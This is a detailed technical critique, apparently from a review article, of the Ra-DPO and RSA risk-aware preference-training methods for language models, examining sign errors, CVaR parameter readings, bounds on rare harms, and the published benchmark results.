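The result also depends on whether Φ gives more weight to high or low values, and the text is inconsistent about this. The main text requires a concave Φ and lists CVaR as an example, but the appendix defines CVaR by the reserve formula, which averages the highest values and is convex. For example, two bets on opposite sides of a fair coin each pay 100 for a win and 0 for a loss, so a mixture of half of each pays 50 for certain. The average over the best half of outcomes is 100 for either bet but 50 for the mixture, which violates concavity. The average over the worst half is 0 for either bet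 and 50 for the mixture, which is consistent with concavity.

The combinations at level 0.9 are:

| What Φ averages | As derived: −Φ(log π/π_ref) | As printed: Φ(log π_ref/π) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth (appendix) | −0.054, from the common token | 0.99, from the uncommon and rare tokens |
| Lowest tenth (concave, main text) | 0.99, from the uncommon and rare tokens | −0.054, from the common token |

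A value of 0.99 means that the ratio selects the tokens that training has suppressed most. A value of −0.054 means that it selects the tokens that training has made relatively more likely and excludes the rare token. The value is then −0.054 whether the rare token keeps its probability of 0.01 or almost disappears, as long as the common token stays at 0.95.

Two of the four combinations lead to the suppressed tokens, and there is a natural argument for each. The first keeps the main text's concave Φ and corrects the sign. A cautious measure of rewards concentrates on the tokens with the lowest Q, which are the ones π* suppresses most. The second keeps the printed definition and treats the log ratio as a cost, so the appendix formula selects the log ratio's upper tail. This agrees with the stated purpose of penalising large deviations, and the figures of 0.99 and 4.6 use this reading.

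The published paper is inconsistent on this point. Its discussion of limitations again requires concavity, explaining that "Concavity implies risk aversion", which is right for rewards and wrong for costs. But its analysis of the loss describes CVaR as a convex, risk-averse function. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio again in a method that aligns a model first for helpfulness and then for safety. It also requires a concave Φ and moves the minus sign through Φ in the same way.

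The entropic formula has a sign problem too. The appendix gives it as (1/β) log E[exp(−βG)], where β is now the degree of risk aversion and G is a return. This treats G as a reward, while the CVaR formula beside it treats G as a cost. The entropic formula also breaks the translation rule, because adding 1 to G lowers the result by 1. If G is log π_ref/π and β is 1, the formula gives log E_ref[π/π_ref], which is log 1 = 0 for every policy that uses only tokens the reference can produce. In the example with β = 5, it gives 0.034, almost all from the common token, while the entropic measure of costs gives 3.7.

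### What μ = 0.99 means

Zhang and colleagues write μ for the parameter of either measure and describe it only as a "risk control parameter". For CVaR they use 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95. The appendix formula has a factor of 1/(1−α) and calls α the level of risk aversion, so the obvious reading is that μ = α and the tail share is 0.01. But some papers on CVaR use the parameter for the tail share itself, in which case μ = 0.99 would mean averaging over nearly everything. Together with the two possible tails, this gives four values for the three-token example:

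| | μ is the level (tail share 0.01) | μ is the tail share (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tail of log π_ref/π | 4.6 | 0.052 |
| Lower tail of log π_ref/π | −0.054 | 0.004 |

The KL divergence is 0.050, so an experiment with an upper-tail share of 0.99 would hardly differ from TDPO. The order of the settings would also reverse, since 0.99 is the strictest of the four values if μ is the level and the mildest if μ is the upper-tail share. A value of 0.95 gives 1.4 under the first reading and 0.056 under the second.

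The appendix makes the level reading more likely, but no passage explicitly connects μ to α. Zhang and colleagues announced in a May 2025 version that their code was open source. How that code sorts the log ratios and what share it keeps determine which of the four quantities the experiments used.

Taking β out of Φ causes a further difficulty with μ in the entropic measure. This step requires positive homogeneity, which the entropic measure lacks and the paper's conditions on Φ do not include. As with discounting, β comes out of the entropic measure only if the risk parameter shrinks by the same factor, so that Φ_μ(βX) = β Φ_{μβ}(X). If Φ has μ = 5 when applied to rewards and β = 0.1, the term in the loss should have a parameter of 0.5, which gives 0.18 in the example instead of 3.7. Conversely, a loss that uses μ = 5 in the ratio corresponds to a risk aversion of 50 towards rewards. One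 can still tune μ, but its values of 5, 7 and 9 then do not directly measure how cautious the underlying preferences are.

### What the two losses reward

Ra-DPO comes in two versions. Both are easiest to read as DPO with extra terms inside σ. The loss for the version called Ra-DPO₁ is

−log σ(u + β D_SRR(x, y_w) − β D_SRR(x, y_l))

A larger number inside σ means a lower loss, so training pushes the sequential risk ratio down along the dispreferred response and up along the preferred one, with equal force. The paper's description of the term as suppressing deviation from the reference is true in Ra-DPO₁ only along dispreferred responses.

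The incentive along preferred responses can be strong. Suppose the trained policy equals the reference at some position in a preferred response, the next token is the common one, and training then makes the change in the example. Raising the common token's probability from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.1 × 0.054, or about 0.005, to u. With CVaR at level 0.99, the ratio term adds another 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46, nearly all of it for suppressing a token that the response does not contain. TDPO's KL term adds only 0.005 for the same change. To gain 0.46 through u alone, the policy would have to make the preferred response 100 times more likely relative to the dispreferred one.

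Ra-DPO₂ removes this incentive. Its loss is

−log σ(u − λδ₂), where δ₂ = β D_SRR(x, y_l) − sg(β D_SRR(x, y_w))

Here sg is a stop-gradient operator, which makes the training software treat the enclosed value as a constant. The value still affects the size of the loss, but gradient updates are no longer aimed at raising it. The ratio along the dispreferred response keeps its gradient, with a weight of λ. When λ = 0, the loss is the same as DPO's. TDPO₂, the corresponding version of TDPO, has the same form, with the sequential KL divergence in place of D_SRR. Zhang and colleagues say they stop the gradient to make training stable.

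Consider a pair with u = 0.3, a ratio of 3 along the preferred response and a ratio of 5 along the dispreferred one:

| | Ra-DPO₁ | Ra-DPO₂ with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number inside σ | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Slope of the loss per unit of ratio, preferred response | −0.048 | 0 |
| Slope of the loss per unit of ratio, dispreferred response | +0.048 | +0.023 |

A negative slope means that training raises the ratio, and a positive slope means that training lowers it. The slopes come from the gradient of the loss. For Ra-DPO₁ this is

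−σ(δ − u) × (gradient of u − gradient of δ)

The factor σ(δ − u) lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The paper omits the σ. The printed factor, δ − u, would be negative for any pair with u greater than δ, and training would then undo what the model had learned. This is presumably a misprint, since software computes the gradient directly from the loss.

The two losses also treat shared text differently. If both responses begin with the same ten tokens, their first eleven next-token distributions are identical, and the contributions of these distributions to δ cancel. In Ra-DPO₁ the gradients cancel too, so the loss does not limit drift at those positions. Ra-DPO₂ treats the preferred response's contribution as a constant, so the gradient from the other response remains and training lowers the ratio at every shared position, including the first token after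 the prompt.

Response length matters in both versions because the ratio is a sum over positions. Suppose every position has the drift in the example, the preferred response has 100 tokens and the dispreferred one has 200. Then δ is about 0.5 when Φ is the mean and about 9.9 when Φ is CVaR at level 0.9, which outweighs any ordinary value of u. A value of λ that works for sequential KL may therefore let the drift term dominate when Φ is CVaR, especially if dispreferred responses tend to be longer.

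All of this assumes that Φ takes the upper tail. With the lower tail, the drift in the example has a ratio of −0.054, while a policy identical to the reference has a ratio of zero. A loss that lowers the ratio along dispreferred responses would then push the policy further from the reference by making the common token even more likely.

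## Which deviations the sequential risk ratio can and cannot limit

Zhang and colleagues introduced the sequential risk ratio because they thought a KL penalty might not be enough for applications that need tight control of risk. They go further with their follow-up method, Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), which they claim suppresses rare but severe harmful behaviour. Except for claims credited to a paper, the calculations below are original and use only the published definition of the ratio. They start with the upper-tail reading, in which high values of log π_ref/π count as bad.

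### A rare token that becomes common

Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful token a probability of one in a million at some position. Training raises this to 0.1, making the token 100,000 times as likely, and multiplies every other token's probability by about 0.9.

For the harmful token, log π_ref/π is −11.5. For every other token it is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. The harmful token has the lowest value because the log ratio is high only for tokens whose probability training has reduced. The mean under the reference and the maximum are both about 0.105. CVaR at every level and the entropic measure at every μ lie between the mean and the maximum, so they are also about 0.105. A stricter level makes no difference because the upper tail contains only ordinary tokens.

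| New probability of the harmful token | Increase | One-step ratio at any risk level | KL(π‖π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 times | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 times | 0.105 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 times | 0.69 | 6.2 |

The one-step ratio is −log(1−x), where x is the token's new probability, so it hardly depends on the token's reference probability. Raising the token's probability to 0.1 gives a ratio of 0.105 whether the reference probability was one in a million or one in a billion. KL(π‖π_ref), which averages under the trained policy, is 1.06 in the first case and 1.75 in the second.

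A change that makes the model safer can have a much higher ratio than one that makes it more harmful. If training cuts the probability of a harmful token from 0.01 to 0.0001, the CVaR at level 0.99 is 4.6, about 44 times the value for a change that creates a 10% chance of harm.

With the lower-tail reading, the harmful token falls within the tail but makes up only a ten-thousandth of it at level 0.99, so the CVaR drops only from 0.105 to 0.104. At level 0.99999 the value would be about −1.06, but this has the wrong sign, because a loss that pushes the ratio down would favour the harmful change. The lower-tail entropic measure has the same problem to a greater degree, with a value of −8.75 at μ = 5.

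There is one exception. The entropic formula in the Ra-DPO appendix has a sign error, and if a program applies it literally to log π_ref/π, the result is

(1/μ) log E_ref[(π/π_ref)^μ]

This is +8.75 for the harmful token at μ = 5. The value equals (μ−1)/μ times the Rényi divergence D_μ(π‖π_ref), which does limit how probable rare events can become. By Hölder's inequality, if the value is at most d, an event with reference probability p has a trained probability of at most e^d × p^(1−1/μ). With μ = 5 and d = 0.1, a token with a reference probability of one in a million could have a trained probability of at most about 18 in a million. But the formula is not translation invariant, as the derivation of Ra-DPO requires, so that derivation does not apply to it.

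The loss can favour the harmful change. If the position belongs to a dispreferred response whose next token is an ordinary one, multiplying that token's probability by 0.9 makes the response less likely, which raises u by 0.1 × 0.105, or about 0.0105. In Ra-DPO₂, the ratio term subtracts only λ times this amount. Zhang and colleagues used values of λ from 0.3 to 0.9, so some gain always remains. In Ra-DPO₁, the two amounts cancel exactly. These results are the same whichever rare token receives the probability, so although training may well not move it to a harmful token, neither term discourages that.

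### The limit that a low ratio does give

Suppose log π_ref/π is at most D for every token at every step, which is the worst-case version of the ratio. Each token then keeps at least e^(−D) of its reference probability. The trained policy is therefore equivalent to a mixture that draws from the reference with probability e^(−D) at each step and from some other distribution the rest of the time. Over T steps, it draws only from the reference with probability e^(−TD). An event that the reference never produces needs at least one draw from the other distribution, so

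P_π(event) ≤ 1 − exp(−TD)

If the reference produces the event with probability p, the limit is 1 − (1−p)exp(−TD), which is close to 1 − exp(−TD) when p is tiny. The limit is therefore additive, and allows about the same amount of new probability however rare the event was. A limit on π/π_ref is multiplicative, so the probability it allows shrinks in proportion to p.

For a response of 1,000 tokens, D = 0.001 allows a new harm with a probability of up to 63%, and D = 0.00001 allows up to 1%. Keeping the probability to one in a million requires D to be about one in a billion. A policy can reach these limits by starting a harmful continuation with probability 1 − e^(−D) at every step.

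The matching bound on expected cost depends on the largest possible cost:

E_π[X] ≤ exp(−TD) E_ref[X] + (1 − exp(−TD)) × (largest cost)

If TD is 0.01 and the largest cost is a million, training could add almost 10,000 to the expected cost. If costs have no upper limit, the increase has no upper limit either.

The tail measure does not tighten the limit on new events, meaning those the reference never produces. Keeping the average of log π_ref/π at or below D at every prefix (the prompt and the text so far) gives the same limit. The probability that the trained policy writes something the reference could write is the reference average of π/π_ref over whole responses. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least the exponential of minus the average total of log π_ref/π, which is at least exp(−TD). TDPO's sequential KL divergence would therefore limit new events equally well.

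The tail measure helps preserve rare abilities. Suppose the reference takes a useful step in a proof with probability 0.01. With a limit of 0.05 on KL(π_ref‖π), training can reduce this probability by a factor of 400, to 0.000025. With the same limit on CVaR at level 0.99, the probability cannot fall below 0.0095. The average log ratio over any 1% event is at most the average over the worst 1%, so the step keeps at least e^(−0.05) of its probability. The CVaR limit gives the same protection to any next-token event with a reference probability of at least 1−α, including the reference's bad habits.

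### A sum along one response

The sequential risk ratio is a sum along one response, whereas a nested value would work backward through every possible continuation:

N(s) = Φ[log π_ref(z|s)/π(z|s) + N(s′)], with z drawn from π_ref(·|s)

Here s′ is the prefix after token z, and N is 0 at the end. If N(s′) is the same for every next token, we can move it outside Φ by translation invariance. If this condition holds at every step, the nested value equals the sum. The condition would hold, for example, if the amount of drift depended only on the position in the response.

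The two can differ in general. Suppose the reference policy chooses A as the first token with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and training changes these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05. The log ratio is −0.05 for A and 0.69 for B, so the first step's CVaR at level 0.9 is 0.69. Training also changes the second step, but only after one of the two tokens, and that change has a CVaR of 1.

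| Second change follows | Sum for a response starting with A | Sum for a response starting with B | Nested value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.69 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |

In the first row, the nested calculation compares −0.05 + 1 after A with 0.69 after B, and the worst tenth consists entirely of A. The sum instead adds the first-step risk of B to the second-step risk that arises only after A, although no single response contains both.

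Because Φ is monotone and translation invariant, the nested value always lies between the lowest and highest sums among the responses that the reference can produce. However, it can differ from the average sum. The average sum, weighted by the reference probabilities, is 1.59 in the first row and 0.79 in the second, so the averages rank the two rows in the opposite order from the nested values. If Φ is the mean, the average sum equals the nested value, and both equal the KL divergence between the two distributions of whole responses.

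Zhang and colleagues suggest that Ra-DPO₂ can restrain drift even when λ is small because the ratio accumulates step-by-step risk through nested measures. Under the upper-tail reading, a simpler explanation is that the ratio is large. In the earlier three-token example, CVaR at level 0.9 was about 20 times the KL divergence, so a λ of 0.3 would act like a weight of 6 on KL. A properly nested ratio would not solve the problem of direction. If the harmful-token change occurred at each of T steps, the nested value would still be only 0.105 per step.

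### Prefixes outside the training data

The Ra-DPO objective averages over prompts and prefixes from the dataset, and the training program computes the ratio only for those prompts and prefixes. Anthropic HH, one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues used, has about 170,000 pairs of responses. Even if every response had the maximum length of 512 tokens, the dataset would contain fewer than 180 million positions. By comparison, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the response to a single prompt can begin with any of 2.5 billion two-token sequences.

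A policy can match the reference on every training prefix but write harmful text whenever a prompt contains a phrase absent from the data. Its sequential risk ratio on the training data is zero. The additive limit does not rule out such a policy, because the limit holds only if D is small at every prefix the reference can reach, including those outside the data. A harmful token alone can also take the model outside the data, because if the reference writes a token once in a million times, the training responses probably contain no examples of what follows it.

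Neural networks generalise, so a low ratio on training prefixes is some evidence of a low ratio on similar prefixes. A developer can check this by measuring the ratio on new text from the same source. The evidence is much weaker for prompts designed to elicit harm.

Even on the training prefixes, the ratio is a term in a loss, so it sets no fixed limit on deviations. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a ratio of 5 along a dispreferred response lowers the number inside σ by 0.25. Making the preferred response 12 times as likely would offset this.

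The loss also contains only the total ratio for each response, so a ratio of 5 has the same effect on its value whether it comes from one token or from small changes at a hundred. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) makes a related criticism of token-level preference methods. These typically split a Bradley–Terry objective for whole responses across the steps, which leaves the policy's optimality at each prefix implicit. Its method instead assumes a Bradley–Terry model for the choice of next token at each prefix, although it still learns from comparisons of whole responses.

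### Preserving abilities and preventing harm

Zhang and colleagues designed Ra-DPO mainly to preserve the reference model's abilities, and for that aim it makes sense to average over what the reference would write. They argue that a safe but incoherent answer has little practical value, and they acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity. For those tasks, they recommend adding risk measures to methods such as Safe RLHF, which trains a separate model to estimate costs.

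The Ra-DPO objective also contains KL(π‖π_ref), which responds to tokens that training has made more likely. At the exact optimum this gives a multiplicative limit for the whole response:

π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp((r(x, y) − V(x))/β)

The log ratio for one token is Q(s, z)/β − log Z(s). By Jensen's inequality, β log Z(s) is at least the reference average of Q, which is at least V(s) if Φ is cautious about rewards. Each token therefore contributes at most (Q(s, z) − V(s))/β, and the sum over tokens telescopes as in the derivation of Ra-DPO. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most exp(1/β), the same limit as for a KL penalty on whole responses. A response with a reward below V(x) becomes rarer than under the reference policy.

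This is the best theoretical argument that Ra-DPO protects against new harms, but it assumes that training finds the optimum at every prefix and that rewards have a known range. Preference data often contain only one label per pair. If no other label contradicts it, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The implied difference in reward then has no upper limit, so the bound no longer restricts the policy.

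RSA follows the recommendation to treat costs separately. Its second stage trains for harmlessness and uses the helpful model from the first stage as the reference. In this stage, the upper-tail ratio can slow safety training. Suppose the next token in a harmful response has a probability of 0.01 under the helpful model, and training cuts it to 0.0001. With β = 0.1, this raises u by 0.46. The ratio term subtracts 0.46λ if Φ is CVaR at level 0.99, but only about 0.004λ if Φ is the mean.

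The severity of a harm also has little influence on the RSA loss, because the comparisons it uses record only which response is less harmful. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cost difference of 20 implies that raters disagree about once in 500 million comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used roughly 27,000 training comparisons, too few to distinguish a difference of 20 from one of 2,000. Their formula for the final policy also has a sign error that makes tokens with higher costs more likely, although the line before it correctly subtracts the cost.

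A ratio-based guarantee against new rare harms needs an upper limit on π/π_ref for the whole response that holds at every prefix the trained policy can reach. Training on a fixed dataset cannot ensure this, but the software that generates text could. It would track the likelihood ratio R of the text so far, using the probabilities after capping. If the overall limit is M, it would cap each next token at M/R times its reference probability and give any excess probability to tokens below their caps. This is always possible because R never exceeds M, so the reference probabilities satisfy every cap. With M = 10, the harmful token in the first example could have a probability of at most 10 in a million instead of 0.1. The software would have to run both models, and the guarantee would be useful only if the harm was rare under the reference.

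The alternative is to apply the risk measure to outcomes instead of log ratios. Reinforcement learning researchers have trained single policies that can adopt different attitudes to the risk in their returns, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to language models. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the trained policy's whole distribution of costs using first-order stochastic dominance, which requires the trained policy to be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. If the cost model is correct, exact dominance rules out any increase in the probability of a disaster, even one that the reference never produces. In practice, the method estimates the distributions from samples and optimises an approximation of the constraint, so it can miss very rare events, as direct testing can.

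## Experiments on language models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Ra-DPO keeps a model closer to its reference than TDPO does while learning human preferences at least as well. They trained three small models: GPT-2 Large (about 0.8 billion parameters) on film reviews from the IMDb dataset, and two models from the open Pythia family (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters) on dialogues from Anthropic HH. Each model's reference was the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, which for Pythia meant imitating the preferred responses.

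### Drift and reward accuracy

The IMDb test compared TDPO with Ra-DPO₁ at the four CVaR settings, from 0.95 to 0.99. The Anthropic HH tests compared TDPO₂ with Ra-DPO₂ at the same settings and at the three entropic settings, from 5 to 9, with λ = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues measured two outcomes, reward accuracy and drift. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy's implied reward is higher for the preferred response, and guessing gives 50%. They measured drift as the sequential KL divergence along preferred and dispreferred responses.

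They report that Ra-DPO₁ drifted less than TDPO on IMDb, with accuracy similar to or higher than TDPO's, and that Ra-DPO₂ "almost always" had higher accuracy and less drift on Anthropic HH.

The differences on Anthropic HH are small in absolute terms. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy in the summary plots ranges from about 53% to 59%, and drift ranges from about 0.4 to 0.9 nats per response. For the larger model, accuracy ranges from about 54% to 58%. So models trained with either method did not predict preferences much better than chance, and they stayed close to their references.

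Zhang and colleagues report results from three random seeds for only one set-up, the smaller Pythia model at λ = 0.5. In that set-up, they describe Ra-DPO₂'s accuracy as comparable to TDPO₂'s but more stable, and its drift as consistently low. The claim of less drift therefore has better support than the claim of higher accuracy.

Sequential KL is also an average, so it does not measure the tail of the log ratio. A method that controls that tail should be judged partly on it, but the paper reports neither the CVaR of the log ratio nor its largest values. The tests do not measure reasoning either, although preserving it was the main reason for limiting drift.

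The IMDb result is slightly puzzling. If Φ takes the upper tail, the Ra-DPO₁ loss rewards drift along preferred responses, yet Zhang and colleagues report less drift and don't except those responses. The large ratio term may soon make the number inside σ large. The loss could then barely decrease further, so training would slow before the policy had moved far.

### A better measure or a stronger penalty

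Replacing the mean with CVaR may reduce drift simply by penalising it more, because CVaR can be many times larger than the KL divergence for the same change in the policy. Raising λ in TDPO₂ would also penalise drift more, but the highest λ tested is only three times the lowest.

The results across λ fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that Ra-DPO₂ had its greatest advantage in drift when λ was small, where TDPO₂'s penalty is weakest. For the smaller Pythia model, the drift plots reach about 1 nat at λ = 0.3 but only about 0.6 at λ = 0.9.

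A fairer test would raise λ in TDPO₂ until both methods had the same average drift, then compare their accuracy and the tails of their log ratios. If Ra-DPO₂ still did better, the improvement would be due to the risk measure itself.

Even that test would not isolate the effect of nesting, because the ratio in the loss is not itself a nested measure. A test of nesting would require training otherwise identical models with a properly nested ratio, the existing sum, and a risk measure of the whole response's log ratio. The models would also have to be matched for average drift. The published Ra-DPO results do not include this comparison.

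### AlpacaEval win rates

DPO, PPO and KTO appear only in a comparison on AlpacaEval, in which an automated judge chooses between two models' answers to each of 805 instructions. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used here in a version that learns from existing data. KTO is a preference method based on a psychological theory of how people judge gains and losses.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Effect of length control (points) |
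|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-DPO₂ | 55.7 | 52.1 | +3.6 |
| Ra-DPO₁ | 53.9 | 53.5 | +0.4 |
| TDPO₁ | 53.0 | 51.9 | +1.1 |
| TDPO₂ | 52.2 | 52.2 | 0.0 |
| PPO | 51.9 | 52.1 | −0.2 |
| KTO | 50.2 | 51.5 | −1.3 |
| DPO | 44.7 | 51.1 | −6.4 |

The length-controlled figures are the same in the May 2025 version by Zhang and colleagues and in the final paper. Both versions name a November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo model as the baseline that most of the trained models beat, and both describe the win rates as "based on" a 12-billion-parameter OpenAssistant chat model. The most natural reading is that GPT-4 Turbo was the opponent and the OpenAssistant model was the judge.

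Pythia models with at most 2.8 billion parameters are unlikely to write better answers than GPT-4 Turbo. A judge that chose at random would give every method a win rate of about 50%, with a standard error of 1.8 points over 805 instructions. All seven raw win rates are within two standard errors of 50%, so the judge may barely have distinguished good answers from bad ones.

The length-controlled rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Before this adjustment, Ra-DPO₂ is 0.1 points behind TDPO₂, so its 3.5-point lead comes entirely from the adjustment. The adjustment lowers the rate for DPO, which Zhang and colleagues say tends to write long answers, by 6.4 points. Adjusting for length is sensible in principle, since automated judges often favour long answers, but it cannot correct for a judge that is poor at recognising quality. The paper's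 margins of error for the raw rates, 1.6 to 1.9 points, match the error expected from the choice of instructions alone, so they do not appear to cover differences between training runs. The margins for the length-controlled rates are smaller, at 0.4 to 0.6 points.

### Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment

Zhang and colleagues had acknowledged Ra-DPO's limits in handling harmful content. In December 2025, they followed it with Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), which treats harm as a separate cost.

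RSA builds on two earlier methods. Safe RLHF, by Josef Dai and colleagues, trains one model to predict a response's helpfulness and another to predict its cost. It then uses reinforcement learning to maximise expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost, adjusting the policy and the weight on cost together. SACPO, by Akifumi Wachi and colleagues, replaces this procedure with two rounds of preference training, first for helpfulness and then for safety, with the helpful model as the reference in the second round. RSA keeps these two rounds and uses the sequential risk ratio to limit drift from the reference model.

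In the theory behind RSA, the policy maximises its risk-adjusted reward minus a KL penalty, subject to a limit d on cost. A nested risk measure scores the cost of the rest of the response. Let Q_r and Q_c be the risk-adjusted reward and cost of writing token z in state s, and let m be the weight on cost that makes the policy respect the limit. The best policy is then

π*(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) exp( [Q_r(s, z) − m Q_c(s, z)] / [(1 + m)β] ) / normalising constant

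The factor 1 + m appears because the method adds a KL penalty to the cost limit as well as to the reward.

The main optimality assumption is Slater's condition, which requires some policy to meet the cost limit with a margin of at least ξ. A suitable m then exists, and it is at most the difference in reward between the best policy and this one, divided by ξ. The paper prints the inequality backwards, with a margin of at most ξ, which any policy would satisfy for a large enough ξ.

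Zhang and colleagues claim that the two rounds recover π*, but the printed derivation does not support this, even after correcting the sign of the cost. The first round weights Q_r by 1/β, whereas the optimal policy weights it by 1/((1 + m)β). If β = 0.1, m = 1, and one token has 0.1 more reward but 0.15 more cost than another, the optimal policy multiplies the first token's relative probability by exp(−0.25), or about 0.78, while the two-round policy multiplies it by exp(0.25), or about 1.28. Using (1 + m)β in the first round would fix the problem, but the developer would have to know m in advance.

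A second theorem states that repeated updates keep improving reward while staying within the cost limit. It relies on the same false lemma about policy improvement as Ra-DPO. It also uses a bound from John Schulman and colleagues' work on trust-region methods, which requires a KL weight that depends on the largest possible advantage, not an arbitrary β.

The experiments do not depend on these theorems, because the practical training does not use the cost limit d. Instead, the developer tries several strengths for the safety round. In a variant called RSA(P), the developer runs a deliberately strong safety round and then averages the resulting model's weights with the helpful model's.

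### Helpfulness and harmlessness scores

The main RSA tests started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model. Zhang and colleagues trained it by updating only a small set of added weights. They measured helpfulness on 129 prompts from AlpacaEval and harmlessness on 83 prompts written for the Safe RLHF study to provoke unsafe answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, scored all the answers.

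The results include Elo ratings, which come from chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The starting model is rated 1000 on both scales.

Limiting drift came with little gain in harmlessness in a comparison of two models trained only for helpfulness. The model trained with DPO scored 1214 for helpfulness and 981 for harmlessness. The model trained with Ra-DPO, which includes a drift term, scored 43 points higher for helpfulness (1257) but only 2 points higher for harmlessness (983). Both were slightly less harmless than the model they started from. This fits the developers' caution about harmful content, although the comparison concerns ordinary harmlessness and not rare disasters.

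Safe RLHF did much better on harmlessness. Its third public model, Beaver v3.0, has ratings of 1047 for helpfulness and 1243 for harmlessness. The second version has a helpfulness rating of 899, lower than the starting model's. Zhang and colleagues downloaded these models instead of training their own, so the comparison mixes differences in method with differences in training.

SACPO is a cleaner baseline because they trained it with the same code and nearly the same settings. Here are the ratings of the two methods without weight averaging:

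| Safety setting | SACPO helpfulness | RSA helpfulness | SACPO harmlessness | RSA harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1070 | 1154 | 1115 | 1123 |
| 0.05 | 1141 | 1247 | 1301 | 1315 |
| 0.025 | 1243 | 1182 | 1394 | 1331 |
| 0.01 | 1267 | 1182 | 1389 | 1404 |

The paper labels the setting 1/β′, where a smaller β′ means a stronger safety round. But harmlessness mostly rises as the reported values fall, so they are probably values of β′ rather than 1/β′.

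Without weight averaging, RSA has no clear advantage over SACPO. RSA is more helpful and more harmless at the two weaker settings, but SACPO is better on both scales at 0.025. SACPO at 0.01 is also better on both scales than three of the four RSA models. The fourth RSA model is 15 points more harmless than SACPO at 0.01 but 85 points less helpful.

The case for RSA rests on the averaged models:

| Weight q | SACPO helpfulness | RSA helpfulness | SACPO harmlessness | RSA harmlessness |
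|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1194 | 1251 | 1059 | 1148 |
| 0.50 | 1170 | 1303 | 1132 | 1266 |
| 0.75 | 1120 | 1323 | 1193 | 1317 |
| 0.90 | 1177 | 1321 | 1430 | 1437 |
| 0.95 | 1190 | 1318 | 1471 | 1391 |
| 0.99 | 1128 | 1306 | 1179 | 1443 |

(The paper's formula gives q as the weight on the helpful model, but its results make more sense if q is the weight on the safety-trained model.)

RSA is more helpful at every weight and more harmless at all but one. However, something seems to have gone wrong with several of the SACPO models. Moving q from 0.95 to 0.99 should barely change the model, yet harmlessness falls by 292 points, and the average answer to an unsafe prompt becomes almost four times as long. In the published samples, averaged SACPO models repeat the same sentences over and over.

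RSA at q = 0.90 also beats the best SACPO model without averaging, by 54 points in helpfulness and 48 in harmlessness. Leads of this size correspond to winning about 57% of comparisons. On 83 prompts, a single head-to-head win rate has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so this is modest evidence in RSA's favour.

It is still unclear whether the risk measure caused the improvement. RSA's losses contain a token-level drift term that SACPO's DPO losses lack, so an ordinary sequential KL term might also have prevented the repetition. Training SACPO with TDPO₂'s loss would have tested this. Zhang and colleagues varied the risk settings, using CVaR at 0.90 to 0.99 and the entropic measure at 1 to 5, but they show the results only as two-dimensional maps in which answers to harmless and harmful prompts form separate groups. A model that refused every harmful request in similar words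 would also produce separate groups, so the maps don't show which setting is safest.

### How the RSA tests measured tail risk

Zhang and colleagues claim that RSA "significantly suppresses tail risks". Their main evidence is a set of box plots of harmlessness scores for eight kinds of harm, including crime, privacy violations and social bias. They report that RSA's scores had a competitive average and varied less than those of the other methods.

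Less variation is encouraging, but 83 prompts across eight categories leave only about ten per category. If a model gave a disastrous answer to 1% of such prompts, a test with 83 answers would miss the problem 43% of the time. The worst 1% of 83 answers is less than one answer, so the test cannot meaningfully estimate CVaR at level 0.99.

The published samples also show the averaged RSA model complying with at least one unsafe request. It wrote a sentence that subtly belittles someone's intelligence when asked to, while the SACPO model without averaging declined. The harm is mild, but one can find it without looking for rare events.

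A second test used R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 records of interactions between users and AI agents. The model under test has to recognise whether a record is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and report results for injection attacks, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Their percentages fit a test with 200 unsafe records and 214 safe ones, which gives these counts:

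| Method | Unsafe records caught, of 200 | Safe records not cleared, of 214 | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 128 | 129 | 56.0 |
| Ra-DPO, entropic | 143 | 141 | 59.0 |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 145 | 136 | 60.3 |
| SACPO | 166 | 165 | 62.5 |
| RSA, entropic | 182 | 148 | 68.7 |
| RSA, CVaR | 162 | 109 | 68.8 |
| Calling every record unsafe | 200 | 214 | 65.1 |

The F1 score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The last row is a new calculation for a rule that labels every record unsafe. This rule would have a higher F1 score than the starting model, both versions of Ra-DPO, and SACPO, so a high F1 score means little here.

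The F1 score understates the result for RSA with CVaR. RSA with CVaR caught nearly as many unsafe records as SACPO with 56 fewer false alarms, a large difference on 214 records. It still failed to clear about half of the safe records. The benchmark measures whether a model recognises danger in someone else's conversation, not how often the model itself causes serious harm.

### Methods that score whole responses

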